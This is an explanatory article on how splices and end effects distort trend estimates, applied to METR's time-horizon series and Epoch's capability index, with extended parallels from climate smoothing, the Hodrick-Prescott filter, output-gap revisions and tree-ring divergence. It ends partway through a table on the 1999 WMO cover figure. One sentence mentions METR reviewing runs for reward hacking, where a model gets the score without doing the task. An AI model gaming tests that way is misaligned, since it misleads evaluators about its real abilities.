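# Splices and end effects in estimates of AI capability trends

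## What are splices and end effects, and which AI trends do they touch?

Researchers estimate how fast AI is improving by testing successive models, plotting the results against the models' release dates and fitting a line through the points. The slope of that line is the trend. The best-known of these series tracks the length of task that AI models can complete. It is produced by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems. METR revised the series in January 2026, after adding tasks to its test and moving the test to new software. The revision changed almost nothing in the trend for the whole period since 2019, with task length still doubling about every 196 days. For models released since 2024, however, the estimated doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. This raised the estimated growth in task length from about tenfold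 a year to about seventeenfold, although METR was measuring mostly the same models as before.

A splice is a single series made by joining measurements from different instruments, methods or versions. An end effect is an error or instability in a trend estimate that arises because there are no data beyond the last point. Both problems are old in climate science and economics, where records are longer and researchers have been able to use later data to find out which estimates were wrong. In AI, splices tend to fall near the end of a series, where end effects also occur, because the tests have changed most often in the last few years.

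### The time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks quickly become too easy. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a May 2025 essay, describes the usual cycle: models learn to get nearly everything right, someone builds a harder test, and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so nobody can plot a long-term trend across them. METR got around this by rating every task, easy or hard, according to how long a skilled person needs to do it.

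In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together a task suite, the fixed collection of tasks used for a measure, with 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 take from a minute to around 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems with a nominal length of eight hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each of those tasks. The AI models then tried each task about eight times. To do such work, a model needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around it that gives it tools, manages its context and sets its limits. The harness in this study let most models run Python and Bash commands and trimmed their working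 text to fit their input limits.

For each model METR then fits a curve that relates success to task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the task's length in human working time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, so the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

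Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, which Anthropic released in early 2025, has a horizon of 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%. These values imply a β very close to 1, and with β = 1 the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). The predicted chance of success is then 59/(59 + 15), or 80%, for a 15-minute task, about 20% for a four-hour task, and 11% for an eight-hour task. On a graph, the horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%, which here is just under an hour.

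The horizon comes from the whole curve, so tasks far shorter or longer than the horizon help to place it, and no task has to take exactly 59 minutes. It measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From horizons to a doubling time

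Estimating a trend requires many models, and analysts usually work with a frontier series, which keeps only the best model at each date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some points from METR's chart: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

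METR's chart has a logarithmic scale because the early models in that list would lie almost flat along the bottom of an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 30 seconds to 4 minutes takes up as much height as the step from 90 minutes to 12 hours. Both are eightfold increases, or three doublings. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals climbs by the same height in each interval, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

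The fit itself is ordinary linear regression on the logarithm:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

The regression chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. This is about 1.7 doublings a year, or slightly more than a tripling.

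The same conversion works roughly with two points. Nine months after the paper appeared, one of its main authors wrote for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold since its publication. Six is 2 to the power of 2.6, so horizons doubled about 2.6 times in nine months, or once every three and a half months or so, which is half the long-run doubling time. A striking rate is easy to get this way, and it depends entirely on the two models at either end.

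The other main series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI computes it by combining results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Its trend is a straight line fitted to the scores themselves, so analysts quote its slope in points per year.

### Where the recent end can go wrong

The slope at the recent end of an AI capability series can shift because of the trend method, the joining of different instruments, or a change in test conditions, even if the models stay the same.

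Some choices in fitting a trend hardly affect the result over a long record but change it a great deal over a short one. In early work for their paper, Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to nine models from 2023 and 2024, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, and got a doubling time of about six months. With the 2024 models alone, it was about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust, so they wrote very short tasks that let them extend the series back to GPT-2 and GPT-3. The choice of breakpoint, the date at which the analyst lets the fitted trend change slope, can matter even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows this for Anthropic's models on the ECI scale. Growth speeds up 1.86 times if the breakpoint is at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it is at Opus 4.6.

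Splicing results from two versions of a test creates a different problem, because a jump caused by the change of test can look like progress. METR's revised figure of 196 days since 2019 relies on a splice. METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it kept their old estimates and fitted one line through these and the new ones. The old and new fits therefore share their three earliest points, which strongly influence the slope of a long line, so the close agreement between the fits is weaker confirmation than it looks.

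The task suite also contains a splice. METR employees supplied the times for tasks of under a minute, using a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. Outside contractors supplied the times for most of the longer tasks under different rules. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in the models' success rates at the boundary between the two sets of tasks.

More splices are coming. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next capability update on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

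A change of method need not create a splice if the analyst applies it to every model. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting and recalculated the horizons of old and new models. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, which slightly flattens the recent slope. The doubling times of 109 and 89 days both predate the correction.

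Test conditions can change while the tasks stay the same. In the original paper, o1-preview and o1 got a slightly different harness from the other models because they seemed to struggle with tools. METR now chooses a harness for each model after trials on a small development set. It also checks whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens (the units of text that models read and write), and human reviewers go through runs that look like reward hacking, where a model gets the score without doing the task as intended. These steps make sense for finding out what a given model can do, but a new model may get tools and allowances that an old one never had, so some of the gap between them on the chart may come from the test conditions.

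The January revision changed the tasks and the software at the same time. METR ran some models under both sets of software to separate the effects, and attributed most of the shift in horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

### Claims that rest on the last few points

Any statement about the current rate of progress depends on the last points in the series, which are often the least precise. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which at 89 days per doubling is about eleven months of progress. He concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artifact. The interval overstates the uncertainty in comparisons between models, since a task suite that happens to be easy raises the horizons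 of both, but one such point is still weak evidence for a new trend.

Claims of acceleration are harder to support than claims about the current rate, because they compare the slope at the recent end with an earlier one. The latest prominent example uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers models the company has not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its technical card for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its own figure included new models still awaiting release. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small relative to the interval, and both figures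 indicate a speed-up, but the change shows how directly a few additions at the end affect a ratio of this kind.

Extrapolation magnifies differences in the assumed current rate. Kwa and colleagues asked when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and the long-run trend gave a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At 212 days each, starting in early 2025, those doublings would finish in mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues also estimated a doubling time of 104 days for 2024 models alone, and at that pace they would finish in spring 2027. The two calculations differ only in the fitting window, which moves the date by more than two years.

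Estimates of growth over many years are much less exposed. METR points out in its follow-up to the paper that the long-run slope changes little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Those values are 2.6 doublings apart, which is a large error for a single model, but GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are more than ten doublings apart and other models lie between them. An error of the same size at the start of a one-year window would equal more than half of the growth in it, since a year holds only about four doublings even at the revised rate of one every 89 days. A modest check also supports the long-run rate. Using only the 2023–2025 models and leaving out the shortest tasks, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 191 days, about 10% shorter than the 212 days they got from all six years.

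A long series can be accurate overall but distorted at the end. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the other 26. METR's Tom Cunningham had already raised the concern that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Older models fail nearly all of these tasks whatever the tasks' true length, so the error would mainly affect the newest points.

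## Why is a trend least certain at the end of a series?

Trend methods estimate the level or slope at a date from the data on both sides of it, but the last date in a series has data on only one side. Better measurement alone would therefore not make the recent end of a capability series reliable. Even if METR had timed people on all its long tasks, the trend at the latest date would still be harder to estimate than the trend two years earlier.

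A centred moving average shows the problem most simply. The five-point version replaces each value with the mean of that value, the two before it and the two after it. This partly cancels chance ups and downs, and if they are independent from one value to the next, it cuts the variance of the noise to a fifth. Because the window reaches equally far in both directions, the mean belongs to the middle date, and the smoothed curve does not lag behind the data.

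If seven yearly values rise steadily from 1 to 7, a five-year average centred on each year correctly gives 3, 4 and 5 for the middle three years. But the average for year six requires a value from year eight, and the average for year seven requires values from years eight and nine, which are not in the series. Longer windows leave more years at the end without a full average. *Appendix 3.A* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 assessment describes a 13-year filter for bringing out changes over decades. At the last year of a record, 41% of that filter's weight falls on years that haven't happened yet.

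### Remedies for the missing half

An analyst can stop the curve two years early, or six years early with the IPCC's filter. This avoids using invented numbers, but it leaves out the years that matter most to anyone asking about the current rate.

Another option is to use only the data that exist. The mean of the last five values is 5 when the series has reached 7, so the curve lags by two years. Averaging just the three available values in the window gives 6, which still lags by a year. Moyhu's *On Mannian smoothing* (2011), a post on a climate blog, points out that this lag is unavoidable when all the weights are positive. With no data beyond the last date, the weighted average date of the data must be earlier than the last date, unless all the weight is on the last point, which leaves the series unsmoothed there.

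Negative weights remove the lag. Fitting a straight line to the last five values and taking its value at the final date is the same as giving them weights of −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. This gives the correct result, 7. But the last value now has a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the variance of the noise is three times what it is in the middle of the series.

The remaining remedy is padding, which means adding made-up values after the end of the series and then applying the ordinary centred filter. The idea goes back at least to 1877. The best-known rules in climate science come from Michael Mann's *On smoothing potentially non-stationary climate time series* (2004), which offers three. Minimum norm pads the series with its long-term mean. Minimum slope reflects the last few values in time, so the series runs back down. Minimum roughness reflects them in time and also vertically about the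 last value, so the series keeps rising. The table applies each rule to the seven values, with a five-point average. Its last column repeats the calculation with a final value of 9 instead of 7, as if chance had pushed the last measurement up by 2.

| Rule | Values added after the 7 | Last three smoothed values | Final smoothed value if the last measurement is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 4, 4 | 5, 5.2, 5.2 | 5.7 |
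| Minimum slope | 6, 5 | 5, 5.6, 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Minimum roughness | 8, 9 | 5, 6, 7 | 9 |

Minimum norm flattens the curve at 5.2 although the data never stop rising, and minimum slope also bends it down. Minimum roughness reproduces the trend exactly, but when the last measurement is off by 2, the curve's endpoint is off by 2 as well. This happens because the rule sets the value k years after the last date T to 2y_T − y_(T−k). In the average at T, each earlier value therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the earlier values cancel and only y_T is left. Moyhu calls this pegging, and notes that with the filter Mann used, the curve passes very close to the last point without touching it.

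Which error is worse depends on the data. Moyhu tried the rules on annual carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa, which climb steadily. The minimum-slope curve strayed from that climb and needed a large correction each year as new data came in. On monthly global temperatures, which had little slope at the time, minimum slope did well, and the minimum-roughness curve changed the most as three successive months were added.

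The IPCC chose minimum slope and acknowledged that it would underestimate the end of any trend. It called this conservative, which is fair when the worry is overstating a rise. But for someone who has to prepare for fast AI progress, an underestimate may not be the safer error.

Mann later weighted the three rules so that the smoothed curve fitted the raw series as closely as possible (*Smoothing of climate time series revisited*, 2008). He reported that this systematically outperformed common default methods, both on the temperature record for 1850–2007 and on simulated temperatures running to 2100. The simulated test favours the method, because a rule that continues the trend will do well on series that mostly keep warming. A close fit to the raw data is also a doubtful criterion at the last point, because a curve that passes through a noisy value fits it perfectly.

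Economic statisticians often take a middle course. X-11, a widely used procedure for removing seasonal patterns, uses end weights that J. C. Musgrave worked out at the US Census Bureau in 1964. His method extends the series along a fitted line, after adjusting the slope for its uncertainty. Moyhu judged Musgrave's method probably the best of those it compared.

Analysts may also pick a rule without noticing. The padding function in the palaeoclimate software Pyleoclim, *ts_pad*, defaults to the same double reflection as minimum roughness. Padding a tree-ring series with thermometer readings avoids invented values, but it turns the end of the curve into a splice.

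### Local regression and the Hodrick-Prescott filter

Local regression, or LOESS, needs no padding. For each date, it fits a straight line or a quadratic to the nearest points, giving closer points more weight, and uses the height of the fit at that date as the estimate. In the middle of a series, the points on either side balance, so a line that is a little too steep hardly changes the estimate. At the end of the series, all the neighbours are on one side, so an error in the slope directly changes the estimate.

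When LOESS fits local straight lines to seven evenly spaced neighbours with the usual weighting formula, an observation has a weight of 0.29 in its own smoothed value in mid-series and 0.63 at the end. The variance of the noise in the smoothed value is about two and a half times as large at the end. In exchange for this extra noise, LOESS follows a steady trend to the last date without a lag.

Economists more often use the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which splits a series y into a smooth trend τ and a remainder. It chooses the trend values that minimize

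Σ(y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ(Δ²τ_t)², where Δ²τ_t = (τ_t − τ_(t−1)) − (τ_(t−1) − τ_(t−2))

The first sum grows when the trend strays from the data, and the second grows when the slope of the trend changes from one period to the next. The constant λ sets the balance between them. With λ near zero the trend copies the data, and as λ becomes very large the trend approaches a straight line. For quarterly data almost everyone sets λ to 1,600.

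The trend bends more easily towards an odd value at the end of the series, even though the formula has no special term for the end. This is because a trend value in the middle appears in three of the squared changes of slope that the formula penalises, while the last one appears in only one. *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2016) derives the filter's exact weights. With λ at 1,600, an observation far from either end has a weight of 0.056 in its own trend value. The paper's coefficients imply a weight of about 0.20 for the last observation, more than three and a half times as much.

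### What happened to real-time estimates

Economists have measured how unreliable trend estimates are at the end of a series by comparing old estimates with later ones for the same dates. The best-known test concerns the output gap, the difference between an economy's actual output and its trend. Central banks use the gap to judge whether an economy is overheating, so they need an estimate for the current quarter.

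In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) applied eight methods of estimating the trend to US output from 1966 to 1997. For the real-time estimate, they applied each method to the figures available in a given quarter, before later corrections, and kept only the value for that quarter. They repeated this for each quarter. For the final estimate, they applied each method once to the data as they stood in early 2000.

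The two estimates can differ because statisticians have revised the old figures or because later quarters have made the trend clearer. To separate these causes, the researchers added a quasi-real estimate, which uses the corrected data but stops at the quarter in question. The gap between the quasi-real and final estimates therefore comes from the later quarters. The table gives their results for four of the methods. The sizes are root mean squares, in percentage points of output.

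| Trend method | Correlation of real-time and final gap | Quarters with opposite signs | Total revision | Revision due to later quarters | Revision due to corrected figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick-Prescott filter | 0.49 | 41% | 1.83 | 1.60 | 0.66 |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 0.82 | 22% | 1.78 | 1.51 | 1.10 |
| Quadratic curve | 0.58 | 35% | 2.91 | 2.63 | 1.06 |
| Single straight line | 0.89 | 49% | 5.12 | 4.34 | 1.44 |

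For the Hodrick-Prescott filter, the typical revision was slightly larger than the typical gap, and in two out of five quarters the real-time estimate put the economy on the wrong side of its trend. Perfect data would hardly have helped, since replacing the original figures with the corrected ones raised the correlation with the final estimate only from 0.49 to 0.55. Large errors also usually lasted for more than one quarter. The errors were worst around the peaks of business cycles, when the estimate mattered most. The real-time gap was then too low by an average of 2.4 points, because the trend had followed the boom upwards and the downturn was not yet in the data.

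The single straight line gave real-time estimates that moved up and down with the final ones but were too low by almost five points on average. US growth slowed after 1973, and for years a line fitted to the whole record still reflected the faster growth of earlier decades. A stiff trend therefore avoids some of the instability at the end of a series but is slow to show a real change. The line with a break got the sign right most often, but Orphanides and van Norden supplied the date of the break and assumed that economists of the time would have accepted it from 1977, about three years after it happened.

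Experts did about as badly as mechanical methods. Orphanides and van Norden compared their results with Federal Reserve staff estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s, which include a good deal of judgement. Revisions to the staff estimates had a root mean square of 2.84 points, against a standard deviation of 2.44 for the estimates themselves.

*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?*, a paper from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, reasonably argues that an inaccurate point estimate can still be informative if the outcome falls within the stated uncertainty. How reliable that stated uncertainty is depends on the model. Orphanides and van Norden checked the error estimates of four statistical models. For two of them, the revisions were about as large as the models implied, or smaller. For the other two, they were significantly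 larger, and in the worst case the typical revision was three times the stated standard error. Unreliable estimates can also affect any work that uses them. In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many gap measures seem quite useful for predicting inflation in hindsight but do much less well with the values available at the time.

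### Hamilton's case against the filter

Hamilton's objection also applies to the middle of a series, where a smoothed trend depends on later data and so contains information that nobody had at the time. In his example of US stock prices, the ordinary filter shows an almost flat trend through the 2000s, with the booms and the crash of 2008 as temporary departures from it. When he estimates the trend at each date using only the data up to then, it rises in expansions and falls in recessions. An observer in early 2009 didn't know that prices were about to recover and would have taken much of the fall as permanent. The smooth line on a chart of the past therefore makes the trend look easier to estimate than it was at the time, or than its latest stretch is now.

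Hamilton also objects that the filter can produce patterns that aren't in the data. It yields smooth, predictable cycles even when applied to a series whose changes are random. The customary λ also has little support. When Hamilton estimated λ from common economic series using the statistical model behind the filter, he got values around 1 or lower, and at λ = 1 the trend is nearly the same as the data.

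Hamilton proposes replacing the filter with a regression of each quarterly value on the four most recent values known two years earlier. He treats the part that the regression doesn't predict as temporary. For a random walk, in which each step is random, this part is the change over two years. Later data affect the result only by changing the estimated coefficients, and this effect shrinks as the series gets longer.

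The replies to Hamilton mostly concern his proposed replacement for the Hodrick–Prescott filter. In *Is the Hamilton regression filter really superior to Hodrick–Prescott detrending?*, Franke, Kukacka and Sacht question whether it is an improvement. Critics point out that its two-year horizon is also an arbitrary choice. The Hodrick–Prescott filter also becomes more accurate at the ends of a series if the analyst first extends the series with good forecasts, and in one comparison of such forecasts, those from Hamilton's regression did worst. These replies don't refute Hamilton's warning about end values, but his remedy is of limited use for AI trends because it measures how far the latest value departs from a forecast made two years earlier, while the usual question about AI is how steep the trend is now.

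### A straight line has the same weakness

Most published AI trends are straight lines, so they involve no padding and no smoothing window. The IPCC warned in the same appendix that linear trends are sensitive too, and that adding or removing a few points at either end can change them markedly. The formula for the slope shows how much. Let t_i be the date of point i and t̄ the mean of all the dates. If the value of point i shifts by d, the fitted slope changes by

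d(t_i − t̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

An error in a point at the mean date has no effect on the fitted slope. The effect grows in proportion to the point's distance from the mean date, so errors in the first and last points change the slope most. Errors also matter more in short records, because the slope formula divides by the sum of squared distances from the mean date, which shrinks quickly as the record gets shorter. For n evenly spaced points, an error of d in the last one changes the slope by 6d/(n(n + 1)) per interval, which is 0.3d with four points and about 0.014d with 20. If all the points have random noise, halving the length of the window makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large.

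A trend is less certain at its end than at its start, even though the first and last points have equal leverage if the points are evenly spaced. There has been less time to revise the last score, and no later releases yet provide evidence about what followed it.

In METR's January 2026 table, for example, four models set a new high between February and November 2025 among those that METR remeasured on its new task suite. Fitting a line to the base-2 logarithms of their horizons gives a doubling time of about 120 days. The table below shows each model's effect on that figure.

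| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon | Doubling time if this value were 20% higher | Doubling time without this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 min | 132 days | 158 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 min | 127 days | 111 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 min | 117 days | 124 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 min | 109 days | 95 days |

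The dates are 0, 51, 164 and 273 days after the first release, so their mean is day 122 and the sum of squared distances from it is 44,490. Claude Opus 4.5 lies 151 days after the mean. Raising its horizon by 20% adds 0.263 to the base-2 logarithm, which increases the slope by 0.263 × 151 / 44,490 = 0.0009 doublings per day, from 0.0083 to 0.0092. The doubling time falls from 120 days to 109. The same change to GPT-5, which is much closer to the mean date, shortens the doubling time by only three or four days.

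An error of 20% is plausible, since METR's correction of March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to that much. Cutting the last value alone by 20% would lengthen the doubling time to about 138 days. The uncertainty in the estimate itself is far larger, with METR giving a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If the other three values stay fixed, the bottom of that interval gives a doubling time of 192 days and the top gives 81 days. The true range for the slope is narrower because the four models share some of this error.

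Raising Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% makes progress look faster. Leaving the model out does so even more, because its point lies below the path of the other three. The line through those three, extended to November, reaches about 504 minutes, while METR measured 320. This gap is hard to see on a chart of all four points because the last point pulls the fitted line down. That line reaches 356 minutes in November, so Claude Opus 4.5 seems to be only 10% below the trend. In this fit, any change in the logarithm of the last horizon moves the line at that date by 76% as much.

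Four points are enough to illustrate the effect but far too few to estimate the trend. METR's fits use more models and longer windows, so the last point has less influence on them, though it still matters for the fit with the shortest window. In the January table, METR estimates the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. It estimates the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days but gives no interval.

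### Refitting without the last points

An analyst can check how much a trend depends on the newest models by fitting it again without the last point, then without the last two, and reporting the results next to the main one. If the slope hardly changes, the claim doesn't depend on the newest models. If it changes by more than the claimed difference, those models are the main evidence for the claim, and readers should know how well they have been measured.

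The check works best when the analyst re-estimates the trend at earlier end points, as in Orphanides and van Norden's quasi-real estimates. With the four models above, an analyst who stopped after o3 would have found a doubling time of 50 days. Adding GPT-5 raises it to 95 days, and adding Claude Opus 4.5 raises it to 120. Each addition changes the estimate by at least a quarter. Revised measurements can also change it. With the horizons from METR's older task suite, the first three models give 135 days instead of 95, a larger difference than adding Claude Opus 4.5 makes.

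Leaving out points for this check also shortens the window, so some change in the slope is normal even when nothing is wrong. If progress really has just sped up, the last points are the only evidence of it, and the check will remove that evidence along with any error. Telling a real speedup from an error takes a formal test for a change of slope, and often more data. The check also can't find an error that several recent models share, such as a bias in METR's estimated times for its longest tasks, because leaving out any one of those models may barely change the slope.

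## Should direct measurements be joined onto a proxy record?

An analyst who distrusts the end of one series can continue it with data from another instrument. Climate scientists have had to decide whether to do this when reconstructing temperatures over the last thousand years. Thermometer records with wide enough coverage go back only to the mid-19th century, so researchers estimate earlier temperatures from proxies such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. Many proxy series ended decades ago because few people return to remote sites for new samples. Some tree-ring series also stop following temperature after about 1960, while thermometers show strong warming.

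Joining direct measurements onto a proxy record became a public controversy in November 2009, when someone released about 1,000 e-mails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia without authorisation. One e-mail described how a CRU scientist had joined thermometer readings to three proxy series for the cover of a report.

### Calibrating and checking a proxy

Trees near the cold limit of their range grow more in warm summers, and the wood they form late in the season is denser. Researchers measure ring widths or densities in many cores and combine them into an index with one value per year. To turn the index into degrees, they take the years that also have thermometer readings and fit a regression:

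T = a + bP + error

Here T is the measured temperature and P is the proxy index. Researchers then apply the fitted coefficients a and b to the index for earlier centuries. This assumes that trees have always responded to temperature as they did in the calibration years.

To check the fit, researchers leave some years with thermometer readings out of the calibration and see how well the proxy predicts them. A common score is the reduction of error:

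RE = 1 − Σ(T − T̂)² / Σ(T − T̄)²

The sums run over the withheld years, T̂ is the reconstructed temperature and T̄ is the mean of the calibration years. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting T̄ for every year scores 0. But a high score doesn't prove that the proxy tracks year-to-year variation. Suppose the withheld years were 0.3 °C colder on average than the calibration years and varied around their own mean with a standard deviation of 0.15 °C. Predicting that colder mean for every withheld year would score 1 − 0.15²/(0.3² + 0.15²), or 0.8.

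The best-known reconstruction comes from Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes, who published a version going back to 1400 in *Nature* in 1998. They reduced the thermometer data for 1902–1980 to a few dominant geographical patterns and related each proxy to the strength of those patterns rather than to its local temperature. For each earlier year, they found the pattern strengths that best fitted the proxies and averaged the resulting map over the hemisphere. They checked the result against temperatures for 1854–1901.

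Wahl, Ritson and Ammann, in *Comment on “Reconstructing Past Climate from Noisy Data”*, point out that the reconstructed mean for the withheld years was within 0.04 °C of the thermometer mean. Von Storch, Zorita and colleagues (2006), in *Response to Comment on “Reconstructing Past Climate from Noisy Data”*, found that the correlation between the reconstruction and the thermometer record in those years was only 0.23, even after five-year smoothing. The reconstruction therefore matched the average temperature, but there was little evidence that it tracked changes from one half-decade to the next.

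*Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium* (Mann, Bradley and Hughes, 1999) extended the record back to the year 1000, though only 12 of its more than 100 proxy indicators reached that far. The reconstruction accounted for 39% of the temperature variance in the calibration years and 34% in the withheld years, compared with 42% and 51% for the version back to 1400. It also depended on a single series, the leading pattern in ring widths from western North America. Without that series, the scores were no longer positive. The series had risen faster in the 19th century than ring widths at the northern treeline. Mann and his co-authors suspected that extra carbon dioxide had fertilised the trees, and adjusted the series to match the treeline data. They widened their error margins and warned that the link between this series and temperature might not have been constant.

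Mann and colleagues concluded that the 1990s were likely the warmest decade of the millennium. Relative to the 1902–1980 mean, the 1990s (more exactly, 1989–1998) stood at +0.45 °C, and the warmest decade before the 20th century, 1166–1175, stood at +0.11 °C. The gap is nearly two of their decadal standard errors. But the reconstruction ends in 1980, so the figure for the 1990s comes from thermometers and the earlier one from proxies. Their graph shows the proxies as a solid line and the thermometer data as a dotted one, so the two records are not spliced. The conclusion still depends on the proxies and thermometers measuring temperature on the same scale.

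### The divergence problem

In 1995, Gordon Jacoby and Rosanne D'Arrigo found that white spruce in Alaska had become less sensitive to temperature in recent decades. Starting in 1998, Keith Briffa of CRU and his colleagues reported the same change across the northern forests, using more than 300 ring-width and density records. From the second half of the 20th century, growth fell behind temperature in much of the region, most clearly in the density data.

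In their review, *On the ‘Divergence Problem’ in Northern Forests*, D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues (2007) use "divergence" to mean a weaker response to yearly temperature, a lower trend, or both. For Alaska, they compared year-to-year changes in ring width with those in summer temperature, which removes most of the effect of trends. The correlation was 0.62 for 1910–1969 and 0.31 for 1970–2002.

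Divergence can bias a calibration. Suppose an index value of 1.0 went with a 10 °C summer before 1960 but with an 11 °C summer afterwards, because tree growth had not kept up with the warming. A calibration on both periods would convert 1.0 into a temperature between the two, so its estimates would be too warm for earlier summers and too cold for recent ones. Many researchers therefore leave the recent decades out of the calibration, although this gives them fewer years for checking it.

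This protects the fit, but it still assumes that trees followed temperature in earlier centuries. If they stopped doing so in the warm late 20th century, they may also have done so in warm parts of the Middle Ages, and the reconstruction would then miss that warmth. The seriousness of this problem depends on its cause. A modern cause, such as air pollution or a thinner ozone layer, would not affect the medieval estimates. But at one treeline site in the Yukon, ring width increased with July temperature up to an average of 12.4 °C and decreased above that, and summers since the 1960s had consistently been warmer than this optimum. With such a curve, a narrow ring could mean either a cold summer or a very hot one, in any century. D'Arrigo and colleagues later cautioned that another correction of the same weather station's record makes the divergence considerably weaker.

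The main reply is a comparison that Edward Cook and colleagues published in 2004. They divided 14 long ring-width records into eight from northern forests and six from further south. Only the northern group declined in recent decades. From medieval times until about 1950, the two groups had followed each other reasonably well, which suggests that the divergence is new and probably has a human cause. But 14 records is a small sample, and extra carbon dioxide may have boosted growth in some of the southern trees, which would exaggerate the modern gap. The records also contain the fewest trees in the medieval period, when an earlier divergence would matter most, so the reply is weakest there.

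Another reply is to use only trees that don't diverge. Rob Wilson and colleagues built a reconstruction for 1750–2000 from 15 series that had kept up with their local temperatures. It rose by 0.18 °C per decade between 1970 and 2000, while measured annual mean temperatures rose by 0.32 °C per decade. The gap disappeared when they compared the series with daily maximum temperatures for May to August instead. Some apparent divergence may therefore come from comparing trees with the wrong temperature, although a record that starts in 1750 can't settle the medieval question.

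Part of the divergence may be an end effect. Trees grow thinner rings as they age, so researchers fit a curve to each tree's growth and remove it. Near the end of the record, this may also remove growth caused by warming. D'Arrigo and colleagues compared reconstructions that used a common growth curve for many trees, which avoids much of this problem, with one that used traditional curves. Between 1970 and 1992, thermometer readings rose by 0.28 °C per decade, while the common-curve reconstructions rose by about 0.20 °C per decade and the traditional one hardly rose at all.

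The review found no single cause, and newer results are mixed. *Beyond maximum density* compares Scots pine in Scotland and northern Sweden. Maximum wood density still follows summer temperature at both sites, but the link between minimum density and July temperature has faded in Sweden. *Climate Regimes Override Micro-Site Effects on the Summer Temperature Signal* covers the same species near its northern limits and reports a weaker signal in both ring width and maximum density, particularly in Western Siberia.

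### The 1999 cover figure

Critics and defenders of the CRU scientists have often used the word "splice" for several different practices. For the cover of its statement on the climate of 1999, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, used a graph that combined three of the four practices below.

| Practice | What the reader sees | WMO cover |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaying | Two labelled curves on the same axes | No |
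| Splicing | One curve, with thermometer values after the join | Yes, in all three curves |
| Truncating | A proxy record without its later values | Yes, in the Briffa curve after 1960 |
| Padding before smoothing | A smoothed proxy curve whose last stretch depends partly on thermometer readings | In effect, through the 50-year smoothing |

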